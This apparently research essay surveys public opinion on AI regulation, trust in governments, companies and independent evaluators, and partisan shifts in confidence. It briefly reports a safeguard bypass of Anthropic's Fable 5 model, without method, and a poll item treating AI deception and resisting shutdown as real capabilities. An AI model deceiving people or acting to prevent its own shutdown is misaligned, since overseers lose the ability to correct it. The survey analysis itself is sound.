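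Three variables had arrows leading to support for legal requirements: people's view of the European Union's planned AI rules, their voting intention, and whether they had recently seen something about AI in the media. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was connected to support only through the view that the EU's rules were too weak.

| Group | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| Think the EU rules are not strict enough | 93% |
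| Think the EU rules are appropriate | 92% |
| Think the EU rules are too strict | 73% |
| Would vote for a party on the left | 94% |
| Would vote for a party on the right | 88% |
| Other, including non-voters | 84% |

Cremaschi and colleagues report that views of the EU rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements, and voting intention 13.4%. The 32.9% appears to be a share of the variation in the model's predicted probabilities, which is much smaller than the variation in people's actual answers. The percentages in the table imply that views of the EU rules account for less than 5% of the variation in actual answers, because nearly everyone supported legal requirements whatever they thought of the EU.

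They go too far in concluding that people's view of how institutions perform drives their support for regulation. Thinking a law too strict is a judgment about the law, and someone could think so while having great confidence in the officials who would enforce it. It is also nearly the same opinion as not wanting legal requirements. And about 77% of respondents had never heard of the EU rules, though only 8% said they did not know whether the rules were appropriate, so most of these judgments cannot have been based on much knowledge of the rules.

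The voting figures come closest to a test of trust. Non-voters probably trust the government less than voters do, and the group that includes them was the least supportive of legal requirements. A party of the left also led Germany's government at the time, so left-wing voters may have trusted it more. But they may favour regulation whether or not they trust the government, and this survey cannot separate the two explanations. Almost three in four of those who thought the EU too strict still wanted rules, although they might be expected to be sceptical.

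### Evidence from Singapore

In Singapore, people who trust the government more tend to be more willing to use AI, though willingness to use AI is different from support for regulating it. Pande and Taeihagh (2021), in *Investigating User Acceptance of Autonomous Systems*, surveyed 500 people there about driverless cars, robots and similar machines. Trust in government predicted the intention to use them, with a coefficient of 0.15. Fear of the machines had a coefficient of −0.05, which was indistinguishable from zero.

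The trust items measured whether respondents thought Singapore's government was receptive to new technology and understood its benefits and risks, so they mainly covered competence and did not cover honesty. The result on risk may also have changed since. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), where both researchers work, the 2024 version of the study found that trust in government raised willingness to use autonomous systems and that perceived risk was a major deterrent.

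If trust in a government makes people more willing to use AI, it could either raise or lower their support for regulation. They might feel safe because they expect the government to regulate AI, and therefore support regulation, or they might already feel safe and see no need for more rules. Singaporeans as a whole seem to lean toward the first view. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a report on a national online survey, describes widespread support for using, researching and regulating AI, along with trust in the national government to oversee it.

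Americans want AI regulation despite having unusually low trust in their government to regulate AI, so high trust cannot be necessary for wanting rules. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27% feared it would go too far.

### What an experiment would have to do

All of these studies compare people who already differ in how much they trust government. To find out whether trust affects support for AI regulation, researchers would have to change the trust of randomly chosen people and see whether their support changed too. No published experiment seems to have done this.

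The closest evidence is a 2023 experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. Researchers gave people general information about ethical AI, then measured their trust and their support for government AI projects. The information had little effect on either, and people's existing trust in government and AI was a better predictor of their answers. The experiment doesn't settle whether trust in government predicts support for AI regulation, because it measured support for a government's own use of AI rather than for rules on companies. It also can't show how a change in trust would affect support, since the information barely changed trust.

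A better experiment could borrow from Peyton's work on redistribution, which used information about political corruption to change trust. One group would read a true account of officials behaving well, another an account of officials behaving badly, and a third something irrelevant. None of the texts should mention AI or technology companies, because a story about officials taking money from a software firm would also change people's opinion of the firm. The researchers would also have to measure trust in companies and perceived risk afterwards, to check that the texts hadn't changed either.

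If the favourable account affected support for a slowdown only by changing trust in government, the effect of trust would be simple to calculate. For example, if the account raised trust by half a standard deviation and support by 0.05, then a one-standard-deviation increase in trust would raise support by 0.10.

The American results suggest that such an experiment should test ability and honesty separately. One text might describe an agency that hired excellent engineers, and another an agency whose officials refused gifts from the industry they oversaw. If the index is a good guide, the first text should raise support for AI rules more. The researchers should then ask both whether AI requires regulation in general and whether participants support a specific rule with a named enforcer, since trust may matter for one question and not the other.

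The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose again that a text raises trust by half a standard deviation. If the true coefficient is 0.23, support for a slowdown should rise by about 0.115 standard deviations, and researchers would need roughly 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true coefficient is 0.09, the rise would be only 0.045, and they would need about 7,700 in each group. An experiment the size of the American survey would probably fail to detect the smaller effect.

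## Whom do people want to oversee the most powerful AI?

Americans trust independent experts more than any government or company to make decisions about AI. If they had to choose between the government and a company, they would give the government the final say, even though few of them trust it much. In several surveys, a third or more of respondents had no opinion on which institution should oversee AI.

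The largest comparison comes from the AI company Anthropic (2026), which had the pollster YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The table shows how many said they trusted each institution to make decisions about the development and use of AI.

| Institution | Trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
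| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The result in the top row suits Anthropic, which has proposed mandatory independent testing of frontier AI, but the result in the bottom row does not. The labels probably explain part of the gap, because hardly anyone objects to independence or expertise, while "the federal government" may make respondents think of a particular president.

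In the same survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. So at least 32% of Americans must want the government involved while trusting neither the federal nor state governments to make the decisions, even if nobody trusted both. Anthropic found almost equal trust in the two levels, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure.

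### Government or company

A dispute in June 2026 gave pollsters a real case to ask about. On June 12, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. The government lifted its restrictions at the end of the month.

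Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while the models were still offline. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. Verasight did not offer "neither" as an answer, so some of the 56% may have trusted neither.

When Verasight asked about such disputes in general, 49% said the government should have the final say, 15% said AI companies should, and 35% were not sure. The answer for companies included a reason (they understand the technology better than regulators) and the answer for the government did not, so any effect of the wording probably favored the companies.

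Party loyalty may have affected opinions of the June dispute, because a Republican administration had given the order. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 38% of Republicans trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more, though Democrats also leaned toward the government. On the general question of who should have the final say, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government.

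Public confidence in technology companies looked stronger in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Each person rated five institutions chosen at random from a list of 15. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports that 41% of those asked had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. For developing AI, confidence was highest in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%), compared with 44% for technology companies.

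The results probably differ because of the type of question, not because the government has since overtaken the companies. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 33% had at least some confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 25% had at least some in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew, like Zhang and Dafoe, had people rate each institution separately, while Verasight made them choose which one should decide. A person can think a company's engineers more competent than any official and still not want the company to judge its own product. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, and 43% thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves.

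Naming Anthropic may have reduced its support somewhat, since Zhang and Dafoe found that people trusted each big technology company named in their survey less than "tech companies" as a group. The effect was probably small here, because "AI companies" did no better on Verasight's general question.

Zhang and Dafoe also found that trust in these institutions did not predict whether people supported developing AI. This surprised them, because people who trust the institutions behind genetically modified food and nanotechnology tend to view those technologies more favourably. They had not planned the analysis beforehand, and in 2018 most respondents had presumably thought little about AI.

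### Partnerships and "none of the above"

When offered a longer list of institutions, many Americans choose none of them. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered 6 or more.

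They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public–private partnership, private firms, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships, and the US government and private firms had moderate support.

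Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Their data give this some support. People who thought it important for the United States to lead in AI were more likely to choose each of the other answers over "none of the above", as one would expect if those who chose it cared less about the subject. But someone who trusts no institution with AI would also choose it, and someone who wanted scientists in charge might too, because the list included no scientific body, university or charity. This is a serious omission, given how well independent experts did in Anthropic's survey.

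Managing and operating AI is also different from regulating it. Ruth, the invented pharmacist, would trust a drug company to run a factory and a federal agency to inspect it. If a pollster asked her who should manage and operate the factory, she would name the company, and the pollster wouldn't learn whom she wanted to inspect it. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought people would find it easier than an abstract question about governance. They also note that some proposals would let only approved operators run the most capable models. Still, a respondent who chose a public–private partnership may have imagined a jointly run laboratory rather than a regulator.

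So the survey only weakly supports Sargent and colleagues' conclusion that many Americans trust international and multiparty bodies to provide oversight. It is more useful for showing how people's choices vary with how much they care about monitoring. The researchers estimated this with a regression that controlled for age, sex, income and opinions about American and Chinese leadership in AI. The table uses their coefficients to compare people who rated monitoring 10 with similar people who rated it 5.

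| Choice | Odds of choosing it over "none of the above", for a rating of 10 compared with 5 |
|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 2.8 times as high |
| US government | 1.7 times as high |
| Public–private partnership | 1.1 times as high* |
| Private firms | 0.6 times as high |
| No oversight necessary | 0.2 times as high |
| Foreign government | 0.2 times as high |

\* Too small a difference to distinguish from none.

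If equal numbers of people with a rating of 5 chose a multinational partnership and "none of the above", then among those with a rating of 10, about 28 would choose the multinational partnership for every 10 who chose "none of the above". People who want more monitoring are therefore more likely to choose international bodies and, to a lesser extent, their own government, and less likely to choose private firms. A stronger wish for monitoring barely increases support for the public–private partnership, one of the two most popular kinds of institution, perhaps because people see it as a way to develop AI rather than to restrain it.

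In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In the survey's regression, a five-point increase in concern roughly doubles the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". It also raises the odds of choosing private firms, but has no detectable effect on the odds of choosing multinational partnerships.

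### Other countries' governments

People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI depends heavily on whether they like that power. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, as well as Americans in March and June. The table gives results from the report, and the first two columns of figures are medians across the 25 countries.

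| To regulate AI effectively | Trust it | Do not trust it | Americans who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Americans trust the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trust their own country. The share who trust the United States, 44%, is well above the 25% who had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate AI in Pew's February 2026 survey. Trust may have fallen between the two surveys, but they also used different answer scales, and people may find it easier to express trust in their country than in its government.

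People with a favourable view of the EU, the United States or China were more likely to trust that power to regulate AI. This was true for China in every country, for the US in every country outside the United States, and for the EU in nearly every country. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the figures were 57% and 12% for the United States, and 55% and 21% for China. Trust also varied with domestic politics. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans.

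Few of these people can have been comparing laws. When Cremaschi and colleagues studied opinion in Germany in 2023, most Germans had never heard of the EU's AI rules. People who know nothing about a regulator probably judge it by what they think of the country or union behind it. But a favourable view is not always enough, since over four in ten Turks who liked the United States did not say they trusted it on AI.

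Trust in a regulator also varies with people's opinion of AI. In Greece, 62% of those mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. So the people who most want protection from AI often doubt that a regulator outside their own country will provide it.

Support for a new international agency is hard to predict, since the agency would have no reputation of its own and trust varies between international bodies. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found more trust in research organisations run by several governments, such as the physics laboratory CERN, than in the United Nations. RAND's survey did not name the members of its "multinational partnership". Only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI, so a partnership that included China might be much less popular. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had no clear preference between national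 and international rules.

### Scientists and company staff

"Independent experts" did best in Anthropic's survey, but most experts who could inspect frontier AI would be AI scientists, whom Americans trust less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared views of the two groups in a probability sample of 1,716 adults in February 2025.

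| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 |

The gap in trustworthiness is more than twice the gap in competence. AI scientists received their lowest rating, 2.33, on unintended consequences. The public seems to think AI scientists know their subject but to have doubts about what their work will lead to.

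The public might therefore trust an expert agency less than it trusts science in general, but that trust could be less politically divided than trust in other scientific bodies. On the full set of questions, liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but they rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. People may well think of AI scientists as employees of OpenAI or Google, and Walter and colleagues did not ask about university and company scientists separately.

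In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. In the results, published as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), international scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about half of adults favoured at least one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

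People trusted researchers at universities and charities much more than company leaders for guidance on AI safety. About one in five trusted nobody. Since the researchers and the companies' engineers have similar training, the difference in trust must come largely from whom they work for.

Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, and the 15% with the lowest scores put technology companies first as decision-makers. They also trusted company executives and engineers about as much as researchers at universities and charities. The 24% with the highest scores put the two kinds of scientific organisation first, but 26% of them trusted nobody for guidance. The link between higher scores and wariness of companies may partly reflect general suspicion rather than knowledge, because the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown.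 A suspicious person could get those questions right without knowing anything about AI.

### Would outside checks win over people who distrust both?

Very large majorities support outside checks on AI. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported review by independent evaluators before release. Respondents could only support or oppose each rule, which inflates both figures a little, but a Quinnipiac poll that counted undecided people separately still found 86% support for independent safety standards.

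Support for independent review is so high that it must include many people who distrust both the government and the companies. Pew's figures show that at least 26% of Americans had little or no confidence in either in February 2026. About 12% of Verasight's respondents opposed independent review. If both surveys describe the same public, slightly more than half of the distrustful group would support review even if every opponent belonged to that group. The same calculation with Quinnipiac's figure gives slightly less than half. The true share is probably higher, since some opponents must trust the companies and see no need for a check.

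Support for independent review may not reflect a preference for independence. In the same Verasight survey, 81% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system, so at least 70% supported both that power and independent review. Many people may support any rule that sounds protective. When Anthropic asked people to choose their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, behind legal liability for companies (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Fathom's *AI Governance* does list verifiable standards among Americans' top priorities, but Fathom promotes its own plans for governing AI.

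To find out whether people care if a tester is independent, researchers could first measure their trust in the government and in AI companies. They could then describe the same safety test to everyone, but randomly vary whether a federal agency, a firm the developer pays, or a panel of university scientists runs it. If people want outside checks because they distrust the government and the companies, the choice of tester should matter most to those who trust neither.

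Outside checks can help a lot even when people hardly trust the evaluators, as long as the company and the evaluators fail for different reasons. Carl, Ruth's distrustful neighbour, thinks an AI company would hide a serious fault 40% of the time, and that an evaluator would miss or conceal a hidden fault half the time. If the evaluator's failures are independent of the company's, 20% of serious faults would get past both. A second evaluator, equally unreliable and independent of the other two, would cut this to 10%.

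Evaluators must be trusted too. Suppose the company chooses and pays the evaluator, who wants to be hired again and so overlooks a hidden fault 90% of the time. Then 36% of serious faults get through, which is barely better than having no evaluator. Licensing could keep out the worst evaluators, but if the government issues the licences, people who think the companies have bought the government will not see the evaluators as independent.

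Publishing the tests helps with this, because rival companies, journalists and university researchers can all look for mistakes, and Carl needs only one of them to be honest and competent. Walter and colleagues similarly argue that public unease calls for open, continuing assessment of how well regulation works. But outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they have no access to, and some results are dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards would have been useful to hackers.

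Outside checks also need someone who can stop a release. If that is the government, the final decision still rests with an institution people distrust. Legal liability, the most popular choice in Anthropic's survey, would rely on courts instead, but courts usually act after the harm has occurred.

Support for an "independent evaluator" may also fall once people know who the evaluator is. Verasight asked respondents about a bill that would transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a random half of them that Senator Bernie Sanders sponsored it. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. A senator is a much more partisan figure than a testing laboratory, but critics could still attack any real laboratory over its funders, its record or its staff's former employers.

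## What happens to these views when another party takes power?

When the US presidency changes parties, supporters of the winning party trust the federal government more, and supporters of the losing party trust it less. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI followed this pattern after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, but support for regulating AI did not. Democrats lost much of their confidence but still want the government to do more. This is good evidence that support doesn't depend mainly on confidence, although a weak dependence could have gone undetected.

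### Trust follows the presidency

Since the 1970s, general trust in government has been consistently higher in the party that holds the White House, according to Bell. The table shows what share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, trusted the government just about always or most of the time.

| Survey | President | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Trump | 12% | 28% |
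| April 2021 | Biden | 36% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Biden | 35% | 11% |
| February 2025 | Trump | 15% | 20% |
| September 2025 | Trump | 9% | 26% |

The two parties' changes nearly canceled out, so the national figure fell only from 22% to 17% between May 2024 and September 2025. In earlier decades, Republicans reacted more strongly than Democrats. Between October 2006, under George W. Bush, and October 2010, under Barack Obama, trust fell from 50% to 7% among Republicans and rose from 20% to 36% among Democrats.

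Of the recent 26-point fall among Democrats, 20 points came by early February 2025, about three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Few people can have learned much in that time about how well federal agencies were working, so Democrats were probably reacting to who was in charge.

The size of the change depends on the question asked. In the Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025), trust among Democrats fell by only 8 points in a year, from 39% to 31%. Among independents, it was nearly unchanged (19% and 20%).

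### Confidence in AI regulation changes sides

Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, the reverse of 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, based on a Pew survey from February 17–23, 2026. In August 2024, under Biden, the figures were 54% for Democrats and 70% for Republicans. Both changes exceed the sampling error, which is roughly three points for a change within one party.

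Some of the change may come from people switching parties rather than changing their views. A Republican who disliked Trump's handling of AI might have stopped calling himself a Republican by 2026, which would leave the remaining Republicans more confident as a group. That could explain a few points of the change but hardly all of it. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check this by tracking people who answered in both years.

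Fox News polls show the same reversal over a longer period. In April 2023, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had at least some confidence that the government could properly regulate AI. By January 2026, the only main groups Fox News listed as having a confident majority were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who call themselves very conservative (52%). The national share lacking confidence had hardly changed since 2023, so the national figure alone doesn't show the reversal.

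Republicans were already more trusting than Democrats two months after the inauguration. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 44% of American adults trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust in it (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Among Republicans, 54% trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats. These levels are not comparable with those of 2024 and 2026 because the questions were worded differently, but the direction of the party gap is clear.

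Party loyalty affects judgments about AI regulation slightly less than it affects judgments about other policy areas. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. The 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

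### A natural test

The change of president is a natural test of whether regulatory confidence drives support for AI rules. If it does, support should have fallen among Democrats as they lost confidence, and risen among Republicans as they gained it. Comparing the parties helps control for anything that affected both, such as frightening news about AI.

McClain and colleagues provide the best earlier measure of support. They report that in August 2024 most people in both parties worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports how 2,257 likely voters answered a similar question in November 2025.

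| | 2024, under Biden | 2025–26, under Trump | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Republicans with little or no confidence in it | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Democrats more worried about too little AI regulation | 64% | 71% | +7 |
| Republicans more worried about too little AI regulation | 55% | 62% | +7 |

Worry about too little regulation rose by 7 points in both parties, although their confidence moved in opposite directions. The rise may come from the change of pollster, since Demand Progress, a campaign group, surveyed likely voters through online panels, while Pew surveyed all adults. But those differences should affect both parties in roughly the same way, and the gap in worry between them stayed at 9 points.

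By a rough calculation, Democrats' support for a slowdown should have fallen by about 3 to 7 percentage points relative to Republicans'. If confidence follows a bell curve, Democrats' confidence fell by about 0.54 standard deviations and Republicans' rose by about 0.24, a relative fall of about 0.8 for Democrats. In Bullock and colleagues' American data, trust in government predicted support for a slowdown with a coefficient of 0.09 or 0.23, depending on the measure. Multiplying 0.8 by these coefficients gives a relative fall in support of 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations, which is equivalent to the 3 to 7 points.

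So the gap between Democrats and Republicans should have shrunk from 9 points to between 2 and 6. It did not shrink, but sampling error in the two polls could account for about 6 points in either direction, so the test can't rule out an effect as weak as the one Bullock and colleagues found. It does count against a strong effect. If the coefficient were 0.5, about the same as for perceived risk, Democrats would have lost 15 points relative to Republicans and would now be less worried than Republicans about too little regulation.

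However, someone who loses confidence in the government has a new reason to worry that it won't go far enough in regulating AI, even if they want the same rules as before. The question about worry could therefore have hidden a fall in Democrats' support for regulation.

Questions that ask directly about the importance of regulation, or about a particular rule, avoid this problem. In the Fox News poll of April 2023, 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans said it was important for the federal government to regulate AI. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll from the summer of 2026, in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Democrats led by almost the same margin in both polls, although they had gone from being the more confident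 party to the less confident one. A pollster with only the 2023 result could reasonably have concluded that confidence produced the support.

On some questions, the parties hardly differ. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) found that 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans wanted the United States to work toward a treaty on AI weapons. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation. Neither question has earlier results by party, so these results show only that low confidence and high support can go together.

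### Why Democrats might still want rules

Democrats seem to have lost trust in the people running their government, but not in regulation itself. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 18 points more than trusted the United States. A third of Republicans trusted the EU. Democrats may also expect that a law passed now will outlast the president and that a different administration will enforce it.

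People can lose much of their confidence that a rule will work and still support it. Carl, the invented neighbour, would support a rule if he thought it had at least a 30% chance of working. If his estimate fell from 50% to 35% after an election, he would still support the rule. If he also came to expect $150 of harm from the companies instead of $100, his threshold would fall to about 21%.

Democrats' opinion of the companies did get worse. In 2024, Pew found that 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 65% and 53%. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations. The coefficient of −0.27 for trust in AI companies implies that this change should have raised Democrats' support by about 3 points relative to Republicans', enough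 to hide the smaller of the two falls calculated above.

### Fear and policy changed too

Concern about AI followed the same pattern. Anderson and Bishop report that between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats and fell 9 points to 50% among Republicans. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI.

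Because perceived risk predicts support for regulation so well, the change between 2023 and 2025 could have raised Democrats' support by 6 or 7 points relative to Republicans', enough to hide nearly all of even the larger fall. But some of the change may have come before August 2024, and that part could not have affected the test.

Fear may not be a separate cause. Democrats may have become more afraid of AI because they no longer trusted the officials who oversee it. If so, losing trust raised their support for regulation by increasing fear and lowered it by making them doubt that rules would work, and the test measures only the combined effect.

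Fear also rose nationally on some measures. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. But in Pew Research Center's polling, the share more concerned than excited about AI barely changed over a similar period, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026.

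The change in policy is a harder problem for the test. The Washington Times describes the new administration as focused on deregulation and national competitiveness, and says it reversed earlier federal oversight measures. A Democrat who wanted the same amount of regulation in both years could therefore be more likely to call existing regulation insufficient in the second.

This probably explains why the parties differ most when pollsters ask about the government's record. In March 2026, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg's figures for "too little" were 77% and 53%. These gaps of 29 and 24 points are at least twice the 12-point gap over a formal review of advanced models. Some Democrats may simply have been expressing dislike of Trump, since only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC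 poll.

The administration's policy has since changed. By May 2026, Trump was considering government oversight of new models, according to the Miami Herald, and on June 2 he signed an executive order seeking voluntary cooperation from AI developers. If Republicans take their opinions from their president, their support for rules should rise when he favours them. A few weeks after the order, 64% of Republicans supported a formal review, which is consistent with that idea, but nobody had asked them the same question before the order.

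### Local officials under one president

Support for regulating AI can also rise sharply without a change of president. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 (524 people) and again in spring 2023 (504). Biden was president both times, but OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

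| Think AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

Support among local Republican officials rose by 25 points in a year. They probably had not come to trust Washington, because in Bell's figures 9% of Republicans in the general public trusted the government in May 2022 and 8% did in June 2023. Local officials may differ from other Republicans, but probably not enough to explain a rise of this size.

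Fear is a more likely cause. The share of officials who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, while the share expecting a positive impact fell from 37% to 22%. Hatz and colleagues note that they cannot rule out other influences during that year. The two parties also had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, and differed more over what the government should do about them.

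This comparison is in some ways cleaner than the one between 2024 and 2026, because the same researchers asked the same question twice, and they asked whether AI should be regulated, not whether the government had done enough. But it covers local politicians rather than the public, and 52% of them felt they were not informed enough to make decisions about AI.

### Other countries

Nobody seems to have published figures from outside the United States on how confident each party's supporters are in AI regulation before and after a change of government, so it is unclear whether the American pattern holds elsewhere. In many democracies, people who voted for the winning side are more satisfied with how the political system works, so a similar change in confidence is plausible. The change might be smaller where parties share power. Germany's Social Democrats led the government in 2023 and stayed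 in it as a junior partner after the 2025 election, so their supporters had less reason to lose confidence than American Democrats did.

Britain would be a good place to test this, because Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. A pollster could repeat the 2023 question about confidence in the British government's ability to regulate AI and compare both sets of answers by party. If Britain resembles the United States, Labour voters should have gained confidence and Conservative voters lost it, while support for regulating AI should have changed little in either group.

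## How does a policy failure change trust, and how long does it last?

An election can change people's trust in their government within weeks, and the next one can reverse the change. A policy failure, meaning a policy that most people think missed its aim or did serious harm, can affect trust for longer. In Britain, trust in the bodies responsible for biotechnology fell during the food scares of the late 1990s, but by 2002 it was higher than before. Across 142 countries, people who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 still trusted their governments less two decades later. This evidence comes from nuclear power, food and disease, not from AI.

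### Bad news and good news

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Slovic (1993) argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain, which he called the asymmetry principle. He described an experiment in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and rated how strongly from 1 to 7. Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news. For example, a cover-up of a safety problem lowered trust far more than a year without safety problems raised it.

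Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often just the absence of one. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. One lie can ruin a manager's reputation for honesty, which takes many honest statements to earn. Distrust also tends to persist, because people avoid institutions they distrust and so have fewer experiences that might change their minds.

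The students were predicting their own reactions to invented news, so the experiment can't show how long a real loss of trust would last. Their existing opinions of nuclear power may also have affected the result. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, examined this possibility by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Bad news again had more effect on trust than good news. But British opinion leaned against GM food, and opponents might give bad news more weight because it agrees with them.

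An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 60% of people oppose GM food, 20% support it and 20% are undecided. News moves a person's trust by 3 points if it agrees with their opinion, by 1 point if it contradicts it, and by 2 points if they are undecided. On average, bad news then lowers trust by 2.4 points and good news raises it by 1.6, even though nobody gives bad news more weight just because it is bad.

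The survey results mostly fitted this explanation. People with clear opinions for or against GM food interpreted events in line with them. Undecided people still reacted more to bad news than to good, as Slovic would have predicted. If this holds more widely, a policy failure mainly confirms what opponents already thought and turns some of the undecided against the people in charge.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) supports this with two surveys in which the type of news and people's initial trust in the nuclear power or food industry both mattered. The kind of failure matters too. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) cites research showing that people react less badly to vague reports and to risks that don't seem to threaten life or health.

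### Beef and genetically modified food in Britain

British officials assured the public for years that beef was safe, then had to admit that it might not be. According to James and Marks, Britain discovered bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in its cattle in November 1986. By 1988 there were 1,000 known cases. The government restricted cattle feed and decided to slaughter all cows suspected of having the disease, but it offered farmers only half of each animal's estimated worth. Critics warned that farmers would hide sick cattle, which would end up in the food supply.

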